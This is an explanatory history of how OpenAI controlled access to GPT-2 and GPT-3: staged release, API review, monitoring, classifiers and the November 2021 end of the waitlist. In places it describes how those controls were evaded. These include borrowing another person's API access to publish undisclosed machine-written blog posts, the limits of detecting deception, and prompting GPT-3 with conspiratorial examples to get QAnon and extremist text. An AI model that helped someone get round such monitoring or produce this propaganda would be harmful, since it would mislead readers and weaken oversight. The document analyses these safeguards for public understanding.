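# OpenAI's removal of the GPT-3 API waitlist in November 2021

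## The announcement of November 2021 and the GPT-2 release before it

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the waitlist for its language model GPT-3. Since the private beta of June 2020, developers had needed to apply for access and wait for approval. Now any developer in a supported country could sign up and start the same day. OpenAI (2021) said its "progress with safeguards" made this possible. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not get access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

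### Using a model and having it

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next piece of text. Given a few lines, it produces a probability for each word that might follow. Adding one of the likely words to the text and running the program again, a few hundred times, produces an article. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, according to whether its predictions are right or wrong. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. The largest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had 1.5 billion, and the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion.

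The file that holds those numbers is called the model's weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model without asking its maker. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on text they choose, and so remove restraints that the maker built in.

An application programming interface, or API, lets people use a model without having a copy of it. The weights stay on OpenAI's servers, and a developer's program sends text there and gets text back. In *Structured Access*, the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane (2022) compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He used the term "structured access" for any arrangement in which people use a model indirectly, under controls set by the model's developer.

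When something goes wrong, a company that runs an API can monitor what users send, close an account, or withdraw a harmful feature. It cannot take back weights it has published, and every recipient can pass them on. Keeping weights private until a planned release is also hard. In 2022 Stability AI put its image generator Stable Diffusion online as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

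The end of the waitlist let more people use GPT-3, but they still couldn't download the model, because OpenAI never published its weights. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights over nine months in 2019, and much of the later access system can be understood only in light of that experience.

### What OpenAI promised in February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model, trained on the text of 8 million web pages, could write a page or more of coherent prose, but a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the data because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam.

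In its GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy publicly again in six months. It set no schedule for publishing the larger versions and did not commit to publishing them. OpenAI called its decision to withhold them an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the same post when it published the 355-million-parameter version. It meant releasing a family of models gradually, so that people could study each one and its effects before the next. The 774-million version followed in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. By then OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) had described staged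 release as a revision of the company's stance, made in May. The February text supports that description. It did not rule out later releases, but a plan to release the model in stages is on record only from May.

The dates matter because OpenAI presented GPT-2 to other developers as a test case of a complete staged release. A procedure fixed in advance would have been a better test than a policy the company worked out as it went along.

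### Hype or rehearsal

The day after GPT-2 was announced, Jeremy Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. They argued that GPT-2 was a bigger version of a model OpenAI had already published, and that keeping it secret served only to generate headlines. OpenAI's decision to brief journalists first made the reaction worse.

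Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and has a good explanation of why the charge persisted. Researchers compete for credit, and anyone who calls their own model dangerous is also calling it a breakthrough. OpenAI staff told Shevlane that the samples had alarmed them, and that some people they consulted had told them not to release anything before the American midterm elections of 2018. Their purpose was also symbolic, because they wanted the field to practise withholding work before it had something really dangerous to withhold. And in January 2019 they had seen Google researchers mention long, realistic machine-written articles as an exciting application, and wanted to be the first to frame the subject.

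These people were defending their own decision, so their recollections can't settle the question of motive. The recollections do fit the February post, which mentioned an experiment. They also support part of the critics' point, since a symbolic act needs an audience.

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, argued for caution in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. An earlier campaign against net neutrality in the United States was exposed because its fake comments all followed nearly the same format, but GPT-2 could word each one differently. Zelikman expected somebody to put a copy of the model online within a few months whatever OpenAI did. He saw value in having the debate early, over a low-stakes case.

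Howard estimated that renting enough processors to train such a model in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore allow at least a couple of months to prepare. It would also shut out small organisations, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could pay to train its own model. He thought the best defence was to give many people the same tools, but said he did not know whether OpenAI should release GPT-2.

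The two sides disagreed about whether open weights help defenders or attackers more. Vanya Cohen, who had just finished a master's degree at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting their own output, and that withholding them therefore mainly slowed the defence. OpenAI's later tests contradicted his claim about detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's report on the episode, found that RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 of similar capacity. Detector builders did need samples of GPT-2's output, but OpenAI had published samples from all four model sizes in May, without the larger models' weights.

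### The evidence for the last step

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported what it had learned, some of it from outside partners working under contract. The partners had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and get written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to "buy time". It recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, partly because auditors may fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

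Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch produced the finding most favourable to release. They had GPT-2 continue the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each of the three larger models, they recruited 200 people to read one story each and rate its believability, accuracy and clarity, then combined the ratings into a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it more inclined to publish the full model.

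The problem with this reasoning is that OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had itself released in August. The rise from the 355-million model is 0.84 points, more than four times the rise from the August model. Each step in a series of small increases can pass this kind of test even if nobody would have accepted the whole increase at the start. Kreps and McCain also expected the difference to become significant with more readers, and the full model's best stories did better, with 19 readers giving it perfect marks, against 14 for the 774-million version.

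Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies' centre on terrorism and extremism collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four ideologies: white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection and prompted each copy with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They then extracted the characteristic words from about 50 outputs per copy and grouped the outputs by topic. Each copy's outputs used the vocabulary of its source texts and mostly matched their positions, though the white-supremacist copy produced an attack on Christianity. Anyone who has the weights can repeat this, and OpenAI would have no way of knowing.

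OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. If the errors fell evenly on human and machine text, a website that screened a million posts by real people would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and in November it accepted that its detector was not good enough to use alone. Accuracy also depended on how the model picked its words. A detector trained on text produced with one method sometimes did no better than chance on text produced with another, although training on text from a more varied method largely fixed this.

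OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, where they found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no sign of anyone writing code to do it. But the 774-million-parameter model had been public for only eleven weeks, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups, the most likely to have both the means and the motive, are also the hardest to observe.

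This evidence suggests that withholding the full model had stopped being useful. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated actors could by then reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released the model. But the evidence does little to show that the model was safe to publish.

### Why withholding bought only months

Reproducing GPT-2 required no secret knowledge, because OpenAI had described the method and published part of the code, and the training text came from the public web. It did require computing power, which Shevlane estimates would cost $25,000 to $50,000, but some researchers could get it free because Google was giving them time on its own chips. One student who received this help told Shevlane that papers on GPT-2-like models were good marketing for the chips.

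One of those users was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, who announced in June 2019 that he had copied the full model and planned to publish it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, partly persuaded him by phone not to. In a second call, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of future AI, argued that this one model would do little harm but that a habit of caution among researchers was worth protecting. Leahy immediately changed his mind. His copy was much weaker than the original anyway.

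On 20 August 2019, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, also of Brown, released one. They and their colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to replicate. Their model scored slightly worse on tests than the full-size original and better than the 774-million-parameter version. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, but Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

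Many groups did cooperate. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 released nothing larger than OpenAI had, and the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters but did not release the weights. Shevlane thinks that companies found this easier than universities because they have managers who can block publication and press officers who worry about it. He calls the staged release a partial success that delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. OpenAI withheld its full model for nine months, so for at least the last two, anyone could already download a near-equivalent.

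The secrecy also led to some of the copying. The Brown students had first wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI was offered a demonstration version of a smaller model, without the weights or any control over how it selected words. The team decided it could not do its research that way and built its own model, Grover, in under two months. It posted the training code and sent the largest version to researchers who asked by email, after looking them up on Google.

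To train their copy of GPT-2 in 2019, the Brown students rebuilt the model's training data as a public collection named OpenWebText. People were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

GPT-2 was cheap enough for students to replicate, and OpenAI had no good way to let outsiders study it without giving them the model itself. GPT-3 took more than a hundred times as much computing to train, and from June 2020 OpenAI provided access to it through an API. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that this move was "unfinished business from GPT-2".

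## How OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 from June 2020

The API began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own staff. An employee told Shevlane that staff had noticed they learned more about their largest models when more colleagues tried them, so some researchers built a service for the whole organisation. The idea of selling access came soon afterwards. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the employee said that showing OpenAI could make money was good for that relationship.

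OpenAI's researchers did not want much attention for GPT-3, so they delayed the paper, filled it with graphs and analysis to make it dull, and put it online in May 2020 without a blog post. On 11 June, OpenAI launched the API, its first commercial product, as a private beta. Early users began to post examples of what GPT-3 could do, including writing working code, and Google searches for the model peaked in late July.

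### The case for an API

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. Revenue from the API would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were expensive to run, so few organisations other than large companies could have used a published copy. The API also made it easier for OpenAI to respond to misuse.

OpenAI was open about its revenue motive. In *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, the Fortune reporter Jonathan Vanian (2020) wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't think the company could succeed in its mission without selling products. Connor Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 as a student, wanted GPT-3's weights to be public, but he supported the argument about running costs. He told Shevlane that the hardware to run a model of GPT-3's size would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he agreed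 that an API was in some ways more open than a download.

OpenAI had held back GPT-2 but was now selling access to GPT-3, a much stronger model. It explained that malicious use is difficult to prevent once a model is public, whereas it could limit the API to customers and uses it had approved. Every application had to pass a production review before it went live.

OpenAI may have written that answer after the launch, because it updated the post on 18 September 2020. On launch day, VentureBeat reported that only "qualified customers" would get access and that OpenAI would cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. The report doesn't mention a production review. It also quotes OpenAI as "developing usage guidelines", whereas in the September text OpenAI said it had already developed them. OpenAI probably wrote many of its rules over the summer, while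 customers were already using the model.

On 22 September Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. "Exclusively" was misleading, since OpenAI kept offering the model through its own API, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted. OpenAI (2020) said the licence was for Microsoft's own products and services and that API customers could continue as before.

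### From the waitlist to a live application

Developers who wanted to use GPT-3 first filled in a simple questionnaire about how they planned to use it, according to Neatorama's *When A Fake, AI-Generated Blog Becomes A Hit* (2020), and then waited for access. By late September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications. Academics could apply to a separate programme, which started with very few researchers and prioritised work on fairness and representation.

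Once OpenAI let them in, most people could start with the Playground, a web page where they typed some text, pressed a button and read the model's continuation. They could choose between models of different sizes, limit the length of the output and set the "temperature", which controls how often the model picks less likely words. To get a translation, they might type an instruction to translate English into French, an example and the word "cheese", and hope that the model would continue with "fromage". The API worked the same way, except that the developer's own program sent the text. With earlier models, developers had more often needed their own copy to fine-tune for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a written prompt, so API access was enough for much of what they wanted.

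OpenAI charged by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. On its review form, it listed a price of roughly $60 per million tokens for the largest model. Each account had a quota, and developers who needed more had to ask. Quotas limit the harm someone can do with one account, and they also protect the model from theft. A rival can train a new model on GPT-3's output, and the new model learns faster if it can see the probabilities GPT-3 gave to words it didn't choose. Shevlane presumes this is why the API showed only the five most likely next tokens by default. An OpenAI employee told him that only one of the company's biggest customers could collect enough output to matter.

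Developers could experiment with little supervision until their application's output reached more than five people, when OpenAI required a production review, also called a pre-launch review. Colleagues counted towards the five, according to *Going live*, a chapter in a Packt developer handbook, and anyone who launched without approval risked losing access immediately, perhaps permanently. A reply in a thread started by a user named Cents on OpenAI's forum confirmed that the rule covered even applications that only searched existing text without generating any.

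In the review, OpenAI considered whether it supported the proposed use, how open-ended and risky the application was, what the developer would do about misuse, and who the end users were. The form, which OpenAI later replaced with a simpler one, required developers to state how much text a user could enter and how much the model could return. They also had to submit a video of the application, no longer than two minutes per feature, in which they tried at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

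In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer, jkane, asked whether OpenAI cared how original an application was. An employee answered that the review was mainly for safety, and that OpenAI tried to give feedback to people it turned down so they could fix the problem. A form and a short video can expose a careless design but are not much use against a developer who lies.

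### Why open-ended applications worried OpenAI

OpenAI called an application open-ended if it let people easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt. The extreme case is a website that passes whatever visitors type straight to GPT-3. This gives every visitor the developer's access without applying for it, and makes OpenAI's other controls useless.

A constrained application is safer because its design limits what even a malicious user can do with it. The developer can restrict it to one topic, cap the length of the output or have a person check the text before anyone else sees it. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* shows how to build an application that answers questions only from a file of answers the developer supplies. Under OpenAI's guidelines, this kind of application was "almost-always approvable", though OpenAI still decided each case separately.

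Many proposals fell in between. In the thread that jkane started, one developer pointed out a possible loophole in the limits on summarising text. A user could upload a document as a file and then ask a question that amounted to "summarise this", and it wasn't clear whether the file counted as user input. OpenAI also kept revising its rules. In February 2021 it clarified that it did not allow tweet or Instagram post generators, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

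OpenAI limited the length of outputs because earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI then ran a pilot study with longer texts and found that this constraint, at least, had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content could be the greater risk, which makes the ban on tweet generators look like a better rule than the length limit.

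### Monitoring 4.5 billion words a day

After approving an application, OpenAI staff sometimes looked at the developer's website, or asked for test accounts and tried to misuse the application themselves. Where OpenAI required a developer to begin every request with a certain prompt, it could check this automatically.

By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using the API and more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. A small team can review 300 applications by hand, but reading one day's output at 250 words a minute would take 37,500 people an eight-hour shift.

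OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. One recognised political content, which would help staff notice if someone was using GPT-3 to write propaganda for an American presidential election. OpenAI also offered developers a content filter for their own applications. An employee told Shevlane that the company wanted technology to do 95% of the monitoring.

A classifier detects only the kinds of misuse its developers anticipated, and OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks it had studied, such as misleading political text. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. Some of this misuse was unexpected or much more common than expected. OpenAI's examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It also admitted that it had responded more slowly to some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

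### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game made by Latitude, a start-up in Utah. Players type what their character does or says, and a language model continues the story. Latitude was already testing the API when OpenAI launched it, and OpenAI used the game in its marketing, as Simonite (2021) reported in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. The game was a very open-ended application because players could type almost anything.

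In April 2021 it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, which had used GPT-3 since summer 2020, were generating sexual stories about children. According to Techdirt, a new monitoring system had revealed this, and OpenAI asked Latitude, the game's developer, to act immediately. But Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it became aware of stories players had published and was the one to raise the matter with OpenAI.

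Altman said that some content decisions are difficult, "but not this one". Latitude still had difficulty enforcing it. The company says it could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games, or build its own very quickly. It built its own, and TechSpot reported that players found it flagged phrases such as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Latitude's software also banned some players by mistake. To stay within OpenAI's rules, Latitude had employees read players' stories. Many players considered this an invasion of privacy, and Latitude stopped in August 2021.

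Some of the banned players hadn't written the offending text. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories that contained such material, and after removing those stories, it concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data. This fits with OpenAI's later account that it had first seen GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic text out of the training data as aggressively as it might have for a product.

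This case is good evidence that OpenAI could enforce its rules, but much weaker evidence that it could enforce them accurately. Latitude writes that "the risk of getting shut down was real", and Latitude changed a game that was already public. It later moved to another main provider.

### Liam Porr's blog

In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to find out whether GPT-3 could write blog posts that people would think a human had written. He applied for the beta but, instead of waiting for an answer, found a PhD student who already had access and was willing to run his prompts.

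For about two weeks, Porr published roughly one self-help post a day. He wrote the title, a short summary and the first few sentences, had GPT-3 finish the post five to ten times, then picked the version he liked best and edited it very little. One post, about overthinking and productivity, reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. The blog had more than 26,000 visitors and gained 60 subscribers, according to MultiLingual's *The GPT-3 AI Language Model Might Be on Your Newsfeed*.

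OpenAI didn't stop Porr, who ended the experiment himself and told Shevlane that he thought this kind of misuse would be very hard to catch. The posts looked like ordinary advice about productivity, which GPT-3's rules allowed people to generate. They were deceptive because Porr published them without saying that a machine had written them, and OpenAI could not tell from the text that he was doing this. A few drafts a day would hardly stand out by volume either.

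The waitlist had not stopped Porr, because OpenAI had approved the PhD student and knew nothing about Porr. It is also hard to tell, when approving someone, what they will do later. Another of Shevlane's interviewees thought someone could easily pose as a researcher studying fake news while running a fake-news factory from the same account.

### Finer control, while nobody could copy the model

Shevlane still considers the API a much better way to control misuse than the staged release of GPT-2. With GPT-2, OpenAI could decide only which size of model to publish and when. A smaller model is worse at nearly everything, so holding back the larger one blocks useful work along with harmful work. Through the API, OpenAI could offer its largest model and still refuse particular uses. Its guidelines for GPT-3 covered matters that hardly came up in 2019, such as medical diagnosis and sorting tweets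 by political opinion. Shevlane thinks the finer controls encouraged OpenAI to consider more kinds of risk, though he grants that GPT-3 was more capable and that OpenAI had had longer to think.

He also argues that a developer can't hold back only a model's harmful abilities, because no part of the model's file contains those abilities alone. Microsoft tried something similar with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive replies, its researchers published the model without the code that produces text from it. People couldn't use the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them access to all of its abilities.

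The API also let OpenAI watch how people used GPT-3 and then tighten or relax the rules. This mattered because the effects of a new technology often become clear only when it is too late to withdraw it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. However, OpenAI had a commercial reason not to ban uses it had previously allowed, since doing so would hurt paying customers. OpenAI alone also decided what to allow. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggests that a neutral third party could make those decisions instead.

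Controlling access works only if people can't get an equally good model elsewhere without restrictions. For GPT-3, the main protection was the cost of computing. Leahy had become one of the leaders of EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers trying to build an open version. Google gave them free time on its chips, as it had for people copying GPT-2, but this time it wasn't nearly enough. By December 2020 they were ready to give up on a full-size model. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered them hardware in return for help testing it, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the delivery.

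EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. The larger model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size and came roughly two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3. Copying GPT-2 had taken only months, and an OpenAI employee had expected the company's advantage to last "a year, at best".

Shevlane doesn't claim that OpenAI planned it this way. The API may have been mainly a business strategy that happened to make misuse easier to control. Despite the cost, companies with enough money built similar models. DeepMind and Huawei kept theirs private, while AI21 and the Canadian start-up Cohere sold access under rules much like OpenAI's. AI21 seems to have followed OpenAI's example closely, because its terms of use often mistakenly linked AI21's name to OpenAI's charter.

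## What changed when the waitlist ended, and how far the safeguards were tested

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to get approval before trying GPT-3, but kept its other controls. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported that developers still needed approval before launching an application. OpenAI also continued to monitor how they used the model and kept its list of supported countries. According to AIwire, OpenAI did not explain how it chose those countries.

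Before the waitlist ended, OpenAI checked a company building a customer-service bot twice, once before it could experiment and once before launch. Now only the check before launch remained. The change was bigger for someone who wanted to generate text in the Playground and paste it somewhere else. A person planning to deceive readers would be unlikely to apply for a production review, and the waitlist had been OpenAI's only check on them before they used the model.

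| | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3, June 2020 | GPT-3, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI widened | Model size, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | Number of users, from its own staff to approved applicants | Number of users, to any developer in a supported country |
| Who approved users | Nobody, once a version was public | OpenAI, before first use and again before launch | OpenAI, only before launch |
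| Could OpenAI withdraw access? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did OpenAI release the weights? | Yes, in four steps | No | No |

### The new content rules

On 15 November, three days before the announcement, OpenAI renamed its "Use case guidelines" to "Usage guidelines" and added a section on content. The older rules mainly covered applications, which many newcomers would not have yet. The new section covered the text itself, so it also applied to people who were only experimenting.

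OpenAI prohibited users from knowingly generating, or knowingly letting others generate, nine categories of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. Some categories were defined much more broadly than others. The violence rule covered text that promoted or glorified violence or celebrated suffering, which did not rule out an ordinary fight scene. The self-harm rule also covered text that merely depicted self-harm. Read literally, the rules let a novelist use GPT-3 to describe a murder but not a suicide. The political rule covered anything meant to influence the political process, true or not.

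OpenAI banned adult content, except for sex education and wellness, because its system could not "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". Latitude's hurried filter for AI Dungeon had run into this problem seven months earlier, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the game. A total ban is easier to enforce because a classifier only has to detect sexual text, not distinguish acceptable uses from harmful ones. OpenAI planned to allow acceptable uses in some categories as its filters improved.

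OpenAI had a rule against deception but no good way to detect much of it. A classifier can often identify a sex scene from the words alone, but identifying a lie requires knowledge of the facts. For example, nothing in the text of Liam Porr's blog posts revealed that he was hiding their origin.

### The safeguards OpenAI credited

OpenAI named three improvements from the previous year: the Instruct models, a question-answering endpoint and a free content filter.

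The Instruct models are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to carry out requests. GPT-3 itself continues text and does not necessarily follow the instructions in it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request in French for a short story about a frog travelling back to ancient Greece, to which GPT-3 responded with more story assignments.

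OpenAI put an early version on the API in January 2021. To train it, contractors wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. People rarely typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3, so at first the contractors had to write the prompts too. They based some prompts on uses described in waitlist applications, so the waitlist helped produce one of the safeguards that OpenAI cited when it ended the waitlist.

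OpenAI's better-known method also uses contractors' rankings of the model's answers. In January 2022, OpenAI published results for models trained this way and made updated Instruct models the API's default, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Those default models were trained slightly differently from the models in the published tests. The results are therefore weak evidence about the Instruct models of November 2021, and the waitlist announcement gave no test results for them. The Instruct models were also optional in November, so a developer who signed up when the waitlist ended could use the original GPT-3 instead.

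The API had a separate question-answering endpoint for applications that needed accurate answers. VentureBeat explained that developers could supply documentation or a knowledge base for the model to draw on, so that it relied less on its training data. This helps prevent unintentional errors, but it doesn't stop a developer from supplying a false document.

Giving GPT-3 a good document does not guarantee an accurate answer. Ouyang and colleagues later tested it on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should have come from the supplied text, and it made something up 41% of the time. They tested ordinary prompts and not the endpoint, which may have done better.

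The content filter was a classifier that checked text after the model had written it. If the filter labelled the text as potentially harmful, the developer could withhold the text from users. OpenAI was also working with some customers to test narrower filters for particular kinds of content. Such a filter helps developers avoid harmful output, but someone who wants that output can ignore the label.

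Judging harm from the text alone is also hard for people. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Someone might use a violent passage to attack a person or to train a better filter.

### What the later Instruct models showed

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained their InstructGPT models in three steps. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It scores each answer, and the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a contractor would prefer one to the other. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000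 prompts, and the researchers adjusted it to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT included information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, about half as often as GPT-3.

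The toxicity results were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction. When told to be toxic, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers found no significant improvement in bias. During training, they had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and in most cases the models followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

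OpenAI acknowledged in January 2022 that training a model to follow instructions could make it easier to misuse. Fortune (2022) reported that someone could very easily teach InstructGPT to be more racist or sexist. InstructGPT was an improvement for propagandists as well as for developers worried that GPT-3's output would embarrass them in front of customers.

The study also included a model trained only on demonstrations, the closest thing to a test of what OpenAI offered in November 2021. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had trained the earlier Instruct models on only part of the demonstrations. On ordinary API prompts, contractors liked the demonstration-only model better than GPT-3 but less than the final models. On the toxicity test it was the least toxic model, but contractors also ranked its answers lowest, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was producing very short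 or broken text.

### How much misuse OpenAI saw

None of the three safeguards could stop a determined user, so OpenAI's claim that it was ready to drop the waitlist depended largely on its ability to notice misuse and respond. Peter Welinder, its vice-president of products and partnerships, told Axios that the rate of misuse it had identified was "really, really low". In its March 2022 review, OpenAI said it had ended the waitlist after gaining "more confidence in our ability to effectively detect and respond to misuse". It also reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors.

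These statements are some evidence for OpenAI's explanation. Staff were looking for misuse and found kinds they had not expected, such as the medical spam and racist role-play, which suggests that they were not relying only on classifiers built to detect political propaganda. But Welinder could only describe the misuse that OpenAI had identified, so a low figure could mean either that people rarely misused GPT-3 or that OpenAI rarely noticed when they did.

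It also came from a period when OpenAI approved everyone who used the API. If the waitlist had kept out some people with bad intentions, or discouraged them from applying, the rate would be low partly because of the waitlist. It would then be a poor guide to what would happen without one. (If the waitlist had kept out almost nobody, as Porr's experience might suggest, removing it was less of a risk.)

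OpenAI did not publish the rate of misuse, but a crude estimate can be made from the hundreds of actors it stopped and its tens of thousands of developers. If those figures mean 200 to 999 actors and 20,000 to 99,999 developers, the share is between 0.2% and 5%. The upper end would not be "really, really low". But the true share could be smaller, because the hundreds may include people who used developers' applications, and the count runs to March 2022, when there were probably more developers. Even a tiny rate can add up at this scale. If one word in 100,000 had come from misuse, GPT-3 would have produced 45,000 such words a day in March 2021.

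In the review, OpenAI said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It also acknowledged that measurement was hard, saying its internal studies of the API's social effects had "often raised more questions than answers". It listed classifiers it had built for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. A reader might recognise all of these from the text itself, but deception and spam, which were also prohibited, depend much more on how someone uses the text.

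The pilot study in the review found that limits on output length had little effect on how often people broke the rules. Of everything in the review, this finding casts the most doubt on OpenAI's explanation. It is a good reason to run pilots, but also a reason not to assume that the other safeguards worked. The review contains no comparable test of production review or the content filter.

Welinder's second argument to Axios was that OpenAI could start "when the stakes are low in some sense" and improve its tools as it learned. This argument doesn't require the safeguards to be very good. The stakes depended on what GPT-3 could do for someone with bad intentions, which two research groups had already studied.

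### Extremist text and disinformation

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse tried to get extremist text from GPT-3 with prompts alone. Their centre at the Middlebury Institute had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings, which took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer and produced a model that could write only in the style of a manifesto. GPT-3 produced similar text within seconds when prompted with a few examples.

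They first asked GPT-3 plain questions about QAnon, the American conspiracy theory about a secret cabal. Its answers were neutral and mostly accurate. For example, it said there was no evidence that QAnon was a military intelligence official. They then asked the same questions again, preceded by three conspiratorial questions and answers, and GPT-3 answered that QAnon was a high-level government insider exposing the "Deep State". They also had it continue threads from a defunct neo-Nazi forum, with several users talking to each other. In another test, it wrote anti-Semitic comments in Russian from English descriptions.

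McGuffie and Newhouse took every published example from their first or second attempt at a prompt, to avoid picking only the best results. They did not measure whether the text persuaded anyone, and recommended a survey to find out.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) experimented with GPT-3 for six months, according to WIRED's *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now*, and published their results in May 2021. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* includes a survey and covers six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. In most of these tasks, a person wrote the prompts or chose among the outputs.

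GPT-3 was best at short messages. Given a set of tweets, it needed little human help to write new ones denying climate change. It easily imitated the style of QAnon posts, although CSET did not know how believers would respond to the imitations. With a human partner, it wrote credible messages aimed at members of particular racial or religious groups in minutes. In what CSET called a small test, it also did reasonably well at rewriting news articles from a chosen point of view.

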